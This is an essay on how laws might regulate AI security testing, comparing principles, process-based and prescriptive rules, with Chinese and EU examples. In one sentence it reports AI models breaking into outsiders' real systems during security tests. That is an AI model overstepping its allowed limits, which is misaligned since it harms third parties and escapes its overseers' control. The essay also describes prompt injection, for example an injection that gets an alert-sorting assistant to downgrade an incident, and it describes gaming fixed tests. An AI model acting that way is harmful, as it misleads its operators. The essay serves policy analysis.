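# Flexible and Prescriptive Regulation of AI Security Testing

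## What is AI security testing, and what makes a rule about it flexible or prescriptive?

AI security testing checks artificial intelligence systems for weaknesses an attacker could exploit and for abilities that would make them useful to an attacker. Testers try to make a chatbot leak private data, insert false examples into a model's training data, or find out whether a model could break into a company's network unaided. Developers do much of this work voluntarily, but several governments have begun to require some of it, and their legislators must decide how much of the test to specify. A flexible law states only a goal, such as a secure system, and lets the developer work out the tests, while a prescriptive law names the test and may also set how often it must be run and what score counts as a pass. There is a wide range of options between the two.

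### Attacks on the system and attacks by the model

"Security testing" covers both tests of system security, in which testers attack the AI system, and tests of offensive capability, in which the model is the attacker and testers measure how far it gets. The two share tools and staff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations that use AI, where securing the components of an AI system is one focus area and thwarting AI-enabled attacks is another.

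The most distinctive of the several ways to attack an AI system is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to applications that join trusted text, such as the company's own instructions, to text from untrusted sources and pass the whole to the model. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an assistant that sorts alerts in a company's security centre. Without stealing a password or entering a server, an attacker plants a few sentences in a page that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them as instructions and downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst hears of it.

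In data poisoning, an attacker acts earlier, inserting malicious examples into the model's training data. An attacker can also steal a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and then run the model without any of the developer's controls. AI systems also have ordinary software flaws, such as an account with too many privileges or a vulnerable plug-in. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers take whichever route is weakest, whether it runs through the model or the code around it.

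The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs capability tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In the trials described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores measure what the models can do and give little indication of what a member of the public could get them to do.

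Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past the restrictions on its output, fall near the border between the two activities. A tester who tries them is testing the restrictions, so the work belongs to system security, even when the feared result is that someone uses the model to attack a third party. A developer can try to repair a weakness in a system, but a high capability score doesn't identify a flaw to repair, so the usual responses are to limit who gets the model or to add safeguards. A statute that requires "security testing" without further detail leaves open which activity it covers.

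### Who tests, when, and with what result

Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The testers may be the developer's own employees, hired specialists or a government institute. They typically work before a release and again after a large change, and they record the failures they cause. Software can do part of the work. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), one model usually generates the attacks, a second is the target and a third judges which attacks succeeded.

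The term "red-teaming" is used differently in computer security and AI development. In computer security, a red team imitates a realistic intruder against an organisation's working systems. Among AI developers, red-teaming has often meant trying hostile prompts on a model. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. No cyber team in those papers exploited an AI component. The AI teams all did, but they did not report scanning the surrounding software or agreeing the terms of the engagement beforehand. If a law required only "red-teaming", two developers could both comply while testing almost entirely different things.

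A penetration test is an authorised attack on a defined system, within an agreed scope and time, to find exploitable weaknesses. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* describes assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", who try to defeat a system's security features. The assessors are often outside specialists, hired before a launch or at regular intervals. They write a report explaining how an attacker could exploit a weakness, what damage could follow, and what remedy they recommend.

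Vulnerability scanning is cheaper and shallower than penetration testing. The system's operator runs a program, often on a schedule, that checks for known weaknesses and returns a list. A penetration tester goes further and establishes whether an intruder could chain the weaknesses to reach something valuable, such as administrator access. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes the two methods in this way.

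Penetration tests of AI systems are harder to report because the same hidden instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want each finding to state how often the attack succeeded and under what conditions. They would also widen the meaning of penetration to include cases like the security assistant, where the attacker did not break into anything. But they would count a model's mistake only if the tester can show that an adversary could feasibly induce it and that it defeated a purpose of the system.

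In certification, an authorised body examines a product or an organisation against a published standard and, if it passes, issues a formal statement that it met the standard at that time. In continuous monitoring, the operator, or an auditor with access, keeps collecting evidence while the system is in use, and conditions set in advance trigger action or a new test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving constant automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as a system's configuration, and using periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as company governance. A new release or a serious incident would also prompt a review.

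Self-assessment and external audit describe who draws the conclusion, rather than further kinds of test. In a self-assessment, the developer might, for example, run a red team, read the results and declare its model secure enough to release. The assessment produces that declaration and whatever evidence the developer chose to gather. In an external audit, an outside body examines the declaration and reports on whether it is justified, either once before release or repeatedly. Brundage and colleagues separate two tasks within such an audit. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and may not involve attacking the system. Evaluation measures or analyses the system or the organisation itself.

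### One duty in four forms

Scholars have classified legal requirements in dozens of ways, using conflicting labels. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for US regulators of hazardous industries, offers a simpler scheme based on whether a rule requires an action or a result, and whether it targets the harm itself or one link in the chain of causes leading to it.

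A prescriptive rule commands an action at one link in the chain, such as installing a particular type of valve or inspecting equipment at a set interval. An outcome-based rule sets a measurable result at one link and leaves the method open, as a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions does. A process-based rule addresses the whole problem by requiring the firm to plan, carry out and document its own risk management. Coglianese and Lazer gave this form its scholarly name in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), stressing that it specifies neither the technology nor the output, and requires firms to do their own planning and write their own internal rules. A principle states the result wanted for the whole problem and leaves the means to the firm, as does the duty of American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards.

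Other authors define these categories differently. The National Academies treat "outcome-based" as a label for general duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) groups outcome-based and management-based requirements with principles, because all are less specific than a detailed rule. For testing, the narrower sense of "outcome-based" is more useful, because a measured result and a general aspiration require very different evidence.

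The wordings below illustrate the difference using one duty, that an AI system must resist manipulation. They do not come from any actual law.

| Form | The duty as a legislator might write it | What an inspector would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The provider shall ensure that the system resists manipulation. | Whether the provider's conduct as a whole fits the goal |
| Outcome-based rule | When testers design attacks against the system's own defences, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts shall succeed. | The measured attack success rate |
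| Process-based rule | The provider shall analyse how an attacker could manipulate the system, test each route it finds, record the results and repairs, and revise the analysis every year. | The analysis, the records, and signs that staff acted on them |
| Prescriptive rule | Before release and every six months afterwards, the provider shall run the 500 attacks in Annex A. It shall withhold the system if more than five succeed. | The date of the test and the number of successes |

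Suppose an email assistant withstands all 500 attacks in the annex, and a month later someone publishes a new attack that works nearly every time. Under the prescriptive rule, the provider still complies, and will still comply at the next test unless someone has amended the annex. Under the principle, the provider is probably in breach until it changes the assistant. Under the process-based rule, compliance depends on whether the provider's analysis was serious and whether it tests the new attack at the next revision. Under the outcome-based rule, the next measurement would reveal the problem if the testers know the attack.

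Resistance to manipulation is hard to measure. A limit on sulphur dioxide works because an instrument can measure the gas in smoke, but no instrument can measure how well an AI system resists manipulation. An attack success rate depends on who attacks, for how long and with what knowledge of the defences. A legislator who wants "1 in 100" to mean the same thing for every provider therefore has to fix some of those conditions, which makes an outcome-based rule more prescriptive.

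*Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a 2018 UK government research paper, found that purely goals-based or purely rules-based regulation is rare in practice. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat specificity as a spectrum and place individual requirements on it rather than whole regimes. A single statute can contain a principle about security in one article and a fixed deadline for reporting incidents in the next.

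### Specificity, legal force and checking

A requirement involves three separate choices: how specific it is, whether it is mandatory, and who finds out if it is not followed. Arguments about "flexible" regulation often treat these as one choice.

The US Federal Trade Commission Act is an example of a broad duty with strict checking. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency, describes how the commission has used the act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices to bring dozens of data security and privacy cases. The commission obtained injunctions requiring companies to build comprehensive security or privacy programmes and, in many cases, to undergo third-party audits. NIST's cybersecurity frameworks are also broad and let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, but they are voluntary.

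A rule's level of detail is also separate from whether it is binding and who does the testing. Technical standards are usually much more detailed than the statutes they support, but they are not binding on their own. The prescriptive wording in the table is both binding and exact, yet a legislature could combine it with self-assessment by letting each provider run the 500 attacks in private, count the successes and keep the completed form. A legislature could also enact the one-line principle and send in government testers with full access to the system. The UK paper mentions combinations too, in which goals are accompanied by non-binding guidelines and by safe harbours, which are described courses of conduct that the law accepts as compliance.

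A legislator can make each of these choices separately, but each affects the cost of the others. An inspector can check a count of failed attacks against a log, but deciding whether a system "resists manipulation" takes expertise and independent judgment. Schuett and colleagues list costlier enforcement among the drawbacks of principles. The loosest arrangement is a principle with self-assessment, because the developer both decides what the duty means and grades its own performance. Critics of flexible rules often have this arrangement in mind, and having an outsider do the grading would resolve part of their complaint.

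### Why AI makes the choice hard

Regulators could usually count on older products staying the same for a while after testing. But AI models, the attacks on them and the methods of testing them all change within months.

In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on a realistic, simulated attack on a large organisation. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which cites the report, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months. In April, AISI reported the first model to finish The Last Ones, its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no planted way in. By 1 December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every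 completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved it once.

Systems also change between releases, as developers adjust the model or the software around it and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Vassilev and colleagues describe the range of effective attacks as wide and "rapidly evolving", and many known attacks have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, small alterations to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, for more than a decade, but Sinha and colleagues see little progress in making classifiers robust to them. They also find that AI red-teaming lacks formal procedures and mature tools.

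A statute that named The Last Ones as its capability test in April 2026 would still have required developers to test models on a small, weakly defended network in December, by which time the strongest models were breaking into a better defended one. A principle would not have become outdated in this way, but developers in April could not have learned from it which test to use or how much testing was enough.

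## When does regulatory theory favour detailed rules over general principles?

Economists who study law recommend detailed rules when people will apply the law often, and general principles when they will seldom need it. Scholars who have observed how firms and inspectors behave under each kind of law are less sure that frequency alone should decide the choice.

### How often will anyone apply the law?

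The economic answer comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A "standard" in this literature is a general norm, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Regulators would call it a principle, and it is unrelated to technical standards. For Kaplow, rules and principles differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Whoever sets a speed limit does that work in advance. Under a duty to drive reasonably, a court does it after the accident, and careful drivers have to guess the result beforehand. The amount of detail is a separate matter, since a rule can be a single sentence and a court may weigh a dozen factors when it applies a principle.

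A rule therefore costs more to write, because somebody has to study the roads and settle on a number. A standard costs more to apply, because drivers, lawyers and judges must think through each case. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and c_r and c_s the costs of applying each of them once. After n applications the rule has cost R + n × c_r in total, and the standard S + n × c_s. The totals are equal when

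n = (R − S) / (c_s − c_r)

and the rule is cheaper beyond that point.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator can spend 5 million on writing a detailed test for AI systems or 0.5 million on writing a general duty. Checking one system costs 50,000 under the test and 300,000 under the duty, which requires experts and argument. The test costs 4.5 million more to write but saves 250,000 per system, so it breaks even at 18 systems. If attacks change so fast that the regulator must rewrite the test every year, it pays the full 5 million again in each later year, while the duty needs no redrafting. The test then breaks even at 20 systems in each of those years.

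| Total cost, in millions (invented figures) | 15 frontier releases a year | 200 ordinary deployments a year |
|---|---|---|
| First year, detailed rule | 5.75 | 15 |
| First year, general duty | 5 | 60.5 |
| Each later year, rule rewritten | 5.75 | 15 |
| Each later year, general duty | 4.5 | 60 |

With 15 frontier releases a year, the general duty costs slightly less than the detailed rule every year. With 200 ordinary deployments, the rule costs about a quarter as much as the duty.

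In the frontier case, a detailed rule costs more than it saves because it has to be rewritten every year. A rule that never needed changing would break even at the eighteenth release, early in the second year. At 15 releases a year, the rule saves 3.75 million in checking, so a 5 million rewrite pays for itself only if the new version stays usable for at least 16 months. AISI needed harder ranges than The Last Ones within months after the first model finished it.

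The formula's most serious omission is the cost of a wrong rule. A detailed test may make the seller of a harmless tool pay to test against attacks that could never reach it, or it may pass a system with a vulnerability that its drafters hadn't thought of. In the example with 200 deployments, the rule saves 45 million in each later year. If the fixed test lets through one extra breach a year, and the breach costs its victims 50 million (also an invented figure), the loss exceeds the saving. A general duty can also fail, when a developer misjudges its own system and the inspector misses the mistake. The comparison depends on which kind of law produces the more expensive errors, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of drafting.

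The formula also leaves out how the law affects behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule published in advance than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act. This favours rules for AI testing, because a developer has to decide how much to test before it releases the model. However, a general duty becomes easier to apply as rulings accumulate, until the rulings work much like a rule.

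### How principles turn back into rules

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines what happens inside firms and regulators once a principle is in force. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, was writing about finance while the UK's financial regulator was moving towards principles. The paper describes seven paradoxes. In each, a principle can produce both the benefit claimed for it and the opposite.

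The first two concern meaning. A principle can make the law's purpose clear to a manager but leave the company's lawyer unable to tell what the law requires. It can help a regulator communicate its aims but also hinder communication. The third concerns compliance. Firms are free to devise their own methods, but they become cautious if they cannot predict which ones the regulator will accept. An AI developer required to make its system "resist manipulation" might then abandon a better test of its own and copy the tests a competitor had used without being penalised.

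The fourth paradox is that principles let regulators act against conduct that nobody foresaw, but regulators can become cautious too, and may interpret principles timidly where politicians offer little support for tough enforcement. The fifth is that compliance departments gain influence under principles if they are already strong, but can be overwhelmed if they are not. The research Black draws on suggests that they were the least developed part of financial firms' internal controls. The sixth is that principles can encourage an ethical culture, but also require firms to treat compliance as a risk calculation, which can stunt that culture. The last is that principles can build trust between regulator and firm, but hardly work unless some trust already exists.

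Several of these stem from what Black calls interpretive risk, the danger that a firm interprets a principle in good faith and the regulator disagrees. Firms try to reduce this risk by asking for more detailed instructions. If the regulator punishes every misreading, firms need those instructions so badly that the principle turns into a set of detailed requirements. Principles therefore suit a regulator that negotiates first and raises penalties in steps if the firm doesn't improve. They are harder to sustain in a country where courts and private litigants do much of the enforcing.

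General principles still let regulators punish conduct that detailed rules don't cover. When Citigroup traders in London disrupted several European bond markets with a strategy that no rule forbade, the regulator fined the bank £4 million under two general principles. Black wants to combine the two approaches in tiers, in which detailed rules support the principles and the principles catch firms that exploit gaps between the rules. In *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010), she judged that the financial crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles and that detailed rules had done little better.

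### When firms differ and results are hard to measure

The 200 deployments differ, although the formula treats them as alike. One may be a hospital's booking assistant, another a programming agent with access to a company's code, and a third a tool that sorts security alerts. Suppose they fall into 20 kinds and each kind needs its own test. Each test then applies 10 times a year, half the break-even number, so the general duty becomes cheaper. The case for rules in ordinary deployments depends on how many deployments can share a rule.

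In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between forms of law depends on how much firms vary and whether the regulator can measure the result. If firms are alike, the regulator can prescribe the technology. If they differ but the result is measurable, it can set a limit on harm and let each firm decide how to meet it. If they differ and the result is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer favour process-based rules. Their cases come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. In food safety, for example, a cannery and a fish smoker have different hazards, and no inspector can test every portion for bacteria.

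Tests of whether an AI system resists attack meet both conditions, because the systems vary and an attack success rate depends heavily on who is attacking. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) accordingly prefer process-based rules for AI. They liken these rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore under its holder's control, and prescriptive rules to a fixed guardrail. Their companion paper, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), bases the argument on general-purpose models, which can do too many different things for one list of precautions to fit them all.

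This form of law needs a capable regulator. *Management-Based Regulation* warns that officials have to intervene at several stages of production and that nobody can say exactly what "good management" is. A developer could write a long analysis of its attack routes that omits the most important one, and only an inspector who knows the subject would notice. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge the need for oversight when they say that a leash protects others only if a human keeps hold of it. *Regulating Multifunctionality* calls for regulators with ample resources, first-rate staff and constant vigilance. Without such regulators, a process-based rule mostly just requires developers to produce documents.

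### A decision for each requirement

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding how specific each requirement should be in legislation, in the regulations an agency issues under it, and in voluntary standards. Requirements are usually least specific in legislation and most specific in standards. The method uses one set of questions to find the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, and another to decide who should fill in the detail.

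| Question | How the answer bears on the choice |
|---|---|
| **How specific should the requirement be at most?** | |
| How well do experts understand the risks? | Specific rules can miss a poorly understood risk or impose needless burdens. |
| Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them? | If not, state a principle. |
| How important is legal certainty? | As a rule of thumb, the more it matters, the more specific the requirement. |
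| Do the firms' incentives match the law's aim? | If they do, leave latitude. If they diverge, prescribe the behaviour or oversee the firms closely. |
| **Who should specify it?** | |
| Who has the expertise and information? | Those who lack both should not write detailed rules. |
| How often will it need updating, and how hard is that? | Frequent changes call for a body that can make them quickly. Legislatures are usually slowest, and standards bodies can be slow too. |
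| Do that body's incentives match the law's aim? | If industry dominates a standards body, the regulator should keep more of the work. |
| Can the higher body oversee the lower one? | Delegate where it can supervise the work or take it back. |

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper and reached widely different verdicts. They recommend keeping duties to evaluate and red-team models abstract for now, even in voluntary standards, mainly because of elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do by giving it tools, better prompts or further training. A model that looks harmless in a careless test may do much more in a thorough one, the best technique varies from model to model, and the developer's staff know their own model best. The most abstract duty would require "adequate methods" of testing. A slightly more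 specific version could call for red-teaming, list the kinds of capability to examine, involve independent testers and require developers to take the results into account when deciding whether to release the model.

Reporting duties can already be quite specific. Governments know roughly what information they need, developers already publish summary documents about their models, and companies have commercial reasons to disclose too little. Security controls, such as measures against the theft of model weights, are moderately suited to detailed rules. They depend on technical details that differ from company to company, and some attacks on AI are still speculative. But national security agencies have long experience of defending valuable secrets against capable spies, and experts have drawn on this experience to write fairly prescriptive guidance.

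Detailed rules similarly suit some kinds of vulnerability reporting better than others. Ordinary software already has well-tried programmes that reward outsiders for reporting bugs, and a law could copy them. Flaws in a model are harder to handle, because the developer may not know how to repair them and publicity could help attackers. For measures against misuse, Schuett and colleagues would let standards bodies set objectives, such as a level of robustness to jailbreaks, without prescribing the technique.

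They advise policymakers to begin with high-level principles for most duties, watch closely how developers carry them out, and urgently build up expert regulators. Oversight could include inspectors who work permanently in developers' offices and a duty to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. As good practice emerges and regulators learn, the law should become more rule-based. US nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, but its first regulators knew more about reactors than the industry did.

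### The seven assumptions in 2026

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues named seven assumptions behind this advice and conceded that relying more on rules might be better if any of them was wrong. Evidence from 2026 supports some of these assumptions better than others.

The first claim is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. Models' progress on simulated attacks leaves little doubt that the risks change quickly. Attacks by AI systems are now better understood than attacks on them. AISI can say which simulated networks a model breaks into and how often it succeeds, but many known attacks on AI systems have no fix.

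Safety practices were also assumed to be immature, and in tests of system security they still are. In 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues were still proposing how testers should report a finding, a question that would already be settled in an older discipline. Capability testing has developed faster, since AISI can run successive models through the same range and compare the results.

The third assumption, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, is weaker now that AISI designs its own difficult tests of model capabilities. But a government still needs the developer's cooperation to run such a test properly, because outsiders cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards.

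Fourth, developers' incentives do not match the public interest, because developers gain from releasing a model while others bear part of the harm. Testing itself can also harm others. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outsiders' real systems during security tests. This suggests carelessness more than a wish to evade the law, but carelessness is to be expected when others bear some of the risk. Schuett and colleagues admit that legislators can't choose between rules and principles on the basis of this assumption about incentives. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule.

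The fifth, that regulators lack expertise and information, is becoming less true of expertise than of information. The UK has shown that a state can acquire the expertise, though running a single testing institute is much less demanding than inspecting hundreds of deployed systems. Information remains a problem because the developer knows what it tried, what failed and what it recently changed, and the regulator may not.

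The sixth, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, looks the weakest. It is plausible for a company's governance, where an experienced auditor can spot a safety committee that never meets. It is less plausible for a red-team report. An inspector who reads that 2 per cent of attacks succeeded has to judge how good the attackers were and what better ones would have done next, which takes most of the knowledge needed to design the test. The inspector also has to repeat this judgment often because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, audit findings go out of date quickly.

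Finally, Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can tolerate legal uncertainty because they are few, large and rich. This still seems right for companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The assumption does not hold for a small firm that builds an alert-sorting assistant on another company's model, although such products are exposed to prompt injection. Schuett and colleagues reserve their demanding regime for frontier developers and want a less onerous one for everyone else. For a small firm, a short list of specific tests may well be less onerous than a broad duty it needs a lawyer to understand.

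The advice therefore holds up better for red-teaming a system's defences, which is still an immature craft that depends on inside knowledge, than for testing offensive capability. For offensive capability, a government that has its own testers could reasonably put more detail into its rules, including a duty to submit models to those testers, provided the statute doesn't name a particular test range.

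### The case for writing rules now

An opponent of flexible duties can accept nearly all of this and still object that principles would take effect before the regulator could oversee them. A legislature can enact a principle in one vote, but expert inspectors take years to recruit. In the meantime, developers interpret the principle and assess their own compliance. Under the fourth assumption, their interests diverge from the public's, and under the fifth, the regulator cannot see enough to correct them. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining principles with close oversight. A government that enacts only the principles may be worse off than one with a crude rule it can enforce.

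Crude rules are easier to enforce than general principles. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's observation that negotiation over principles suits firms that know their duties and want to fulfil them. Firms that lack both that knowledge and that willingness need clear rules, because a supervisor can simply tell them what the rule requires. If the law only requires "adequate" testing, an official has to prove in court, against a rich developer's experts, that the developer's testing fell short.

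Legal certainty helps customers and security teams as well as the developer's lawyers. When the law requires a particular test, customers can find out what it covered. A security team that wants two more weeks before a launch can also make a stronger case than if the law required only reasonable care. Black's account also suggests that firms will press for detailed rules anyway in a country where courts punish misreadings heavily, so a legislature might do better to write them deliberately.

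A rule can also set a minimum standard. In *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, former Obama administration lawyer Ilona Cohen argues that everyone should meet the same baseline because an organisation is only as secure as its weakest component. She draws on her memory of a breach at the US government's personnel office that involved more than 20 million records. Cohen also warns that regulations can take years to write and may be irrelevant by the time they arrive, so she wants continuing tests on top of the baseline. She has an interest in the matter as chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that helps organisations find vulnerabilities.

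The weakness in the case for detailed rules is that firms can game them. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a stark example of a firm gaming a fixed test. Black points out that precise targets invite the same behaviour as detailed rules, as studies of British hospitals showed. How much this matters depends on the duty. A developer can do little to game a deadline for reporting a break-in or an obligation to let outside testers in, so the argument for rules is strong for these duties even while the science is young. But if a rule requires testing against a published list of attacks, the developer can train its model to resist every attack on the list and leave it just as vulnerable to others.

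## Which laws and standards spell out how an AI system must be tested?

China's requirements for generative AI specify the size of the test, the sample and the pass mark. The European Union's AI Act sets a security goal for high-risk AI systems, and the EU has asked standards bodies to supply the method, but they have not finished it. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard based on a British code of practice, requires testing but leaves almost everything about the test to the developer.

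### China's numbered test

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the Chinese requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 in November 2025.

Both support the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a July 2023 regulation. According to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, the 2024 document sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17. A provider submits its assessment report when it files the service with the authorities. The national standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover a popular chatbot.

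For the main test, the provider writes a bank of questions designed to draw out bad answers. The bank must cover 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and inaccurate medical information. Staff put a random sample of the questions to the model and judge the answers. Software then judges the answers to another random sample. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. The pass mark applies to the model's output before any outside filtering.

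A model could do well on that test by refusing every question, so the provider also needs one bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
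|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all listed risks, in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items judged by people, and 10% of all data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

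The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks concerning "socialist core values" and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider chooses the subjects of the remaining 870. Because the pass mark is an average, a model could fail every question on four of the 17 risks, at 50 questions each, and still score 90 per cent.

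Providers should update the question banks at least once a month. Neither document sets a schedule for repeating the whole assessment, but providers must arrange a new assessment after important model updates.

### How firm the Chinese numbers are

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. The standard has practical force because officials can refer to it when they judge a service in the filing procedure. The 2024 document set requirements for samples and pass marks, while its question bank sizes were recommendations that could not affect the overall verdict. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent pass mark in its main text but moves the bank sizes, samples and refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference", which turns a prescriptive rule into an outcome-based rule with a suggested method.

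TC260 relaxed at least one other numerical requirement. The 2024 document required a provider to take measures such as suspending service if a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the national standard, the provider sets the threshold and announces it to users.

The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. TC260 required an in-house report to be signed by the organisation's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The report had to record a separate result for each provision. A provider could depart from a provision if it explained why and proved that its own measure was equally effective. The overall verdict would then be that the provider "partially" met the requirements, which carried no automatic penalty under the document.

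There is little public evidence of how strictly officials apply these rules. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. Providers must tell users about a service's limitations but not its test results, so outsiders cannot compare pass rates.

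Developers also have a large part in setting the tests their own models must pass. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft the national standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Each provider also writes its own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not require different questions for the final assessment. A provider could therefore train its model on the questions used to assess it. Monthly updates to the question bank make this less useful, but the provider writes those updates too.

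### Few of the numbers concern attacks

Nearly all the Chinese pass marks concern the content a model produces, and none measures how well the system resists an attacker. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. The drafters' English title uses "security", but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

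The standard does require providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. They must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, and audit the surrounding code for vulnerabilities. Under the appendix, assessors check these duties by reviewing documents. They look at whether the provider has a way of detecting malicious inputs and has kept logs, but they do not have to attempt an injection. Because these rules are process-based, a provider with poor defences but good records might satisfy them.

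The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to the danger that generative AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for either.

China's rules roughly fit the advice of Coglianese and Lazer, who favour process-based rules where firms differ and results are hard to measure. A reviewer with a list of 31 risks can decide whether an answer contains one of them, so TC260 could set a percentage as the standard. For resistance to attack, TC260 asked for procedures and records instead. China therefore shows that a government can quickly write a numerical test for content, but offers much less evidence about numerical tests of security.

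### From Article 15 to a European standard

The AI Act divides the task of setting requirements between legislators and standards bodies. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers' technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article does not specify a test method, how often to test or a required score.

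High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists examples including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 40 connects this general duty to detailed standards. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the law presumes a system which conforms to such a standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but it must then show with its own evidence that the system satisfies Article 15. This makes the standard attractive, especially to a small firm that lacks the resources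 for a long argument with a regulator about what "appropriate" means.

CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write the standards. Their draft on AI cybersecurity is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*. Under this draft, the provider first describes how and where the system will operate, lists the assets an attacker might want, and identifies vulnerabilities and threats. It then decides which risks matter, chooses measures against them, tests the system and documents the results.

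The draft's testing clause covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm, as well as combined red-team exercises. It also covers which points in a system's life trigger a test and how much testers should assume an attacker knows. Attack success rates depend on that knowledge, so including it makes the clause more precise than Article 15.

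The draft is still much closer to a process-based rule than to China's numbered test. Its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for each kind of system and attack. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also states that it doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

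Because the legislators delegated the detail, the drafters have been able to deal with attacks that Article 15 does not name, such as prompt injection. The draft defines both a form that uses hidden instructions and a direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions into the system. However, the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and ordinary software, so a provider will need other standards for that. Sinha and colleagues found that AI red teams already tended to neglect the surrounding software.

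### Why the European method is late

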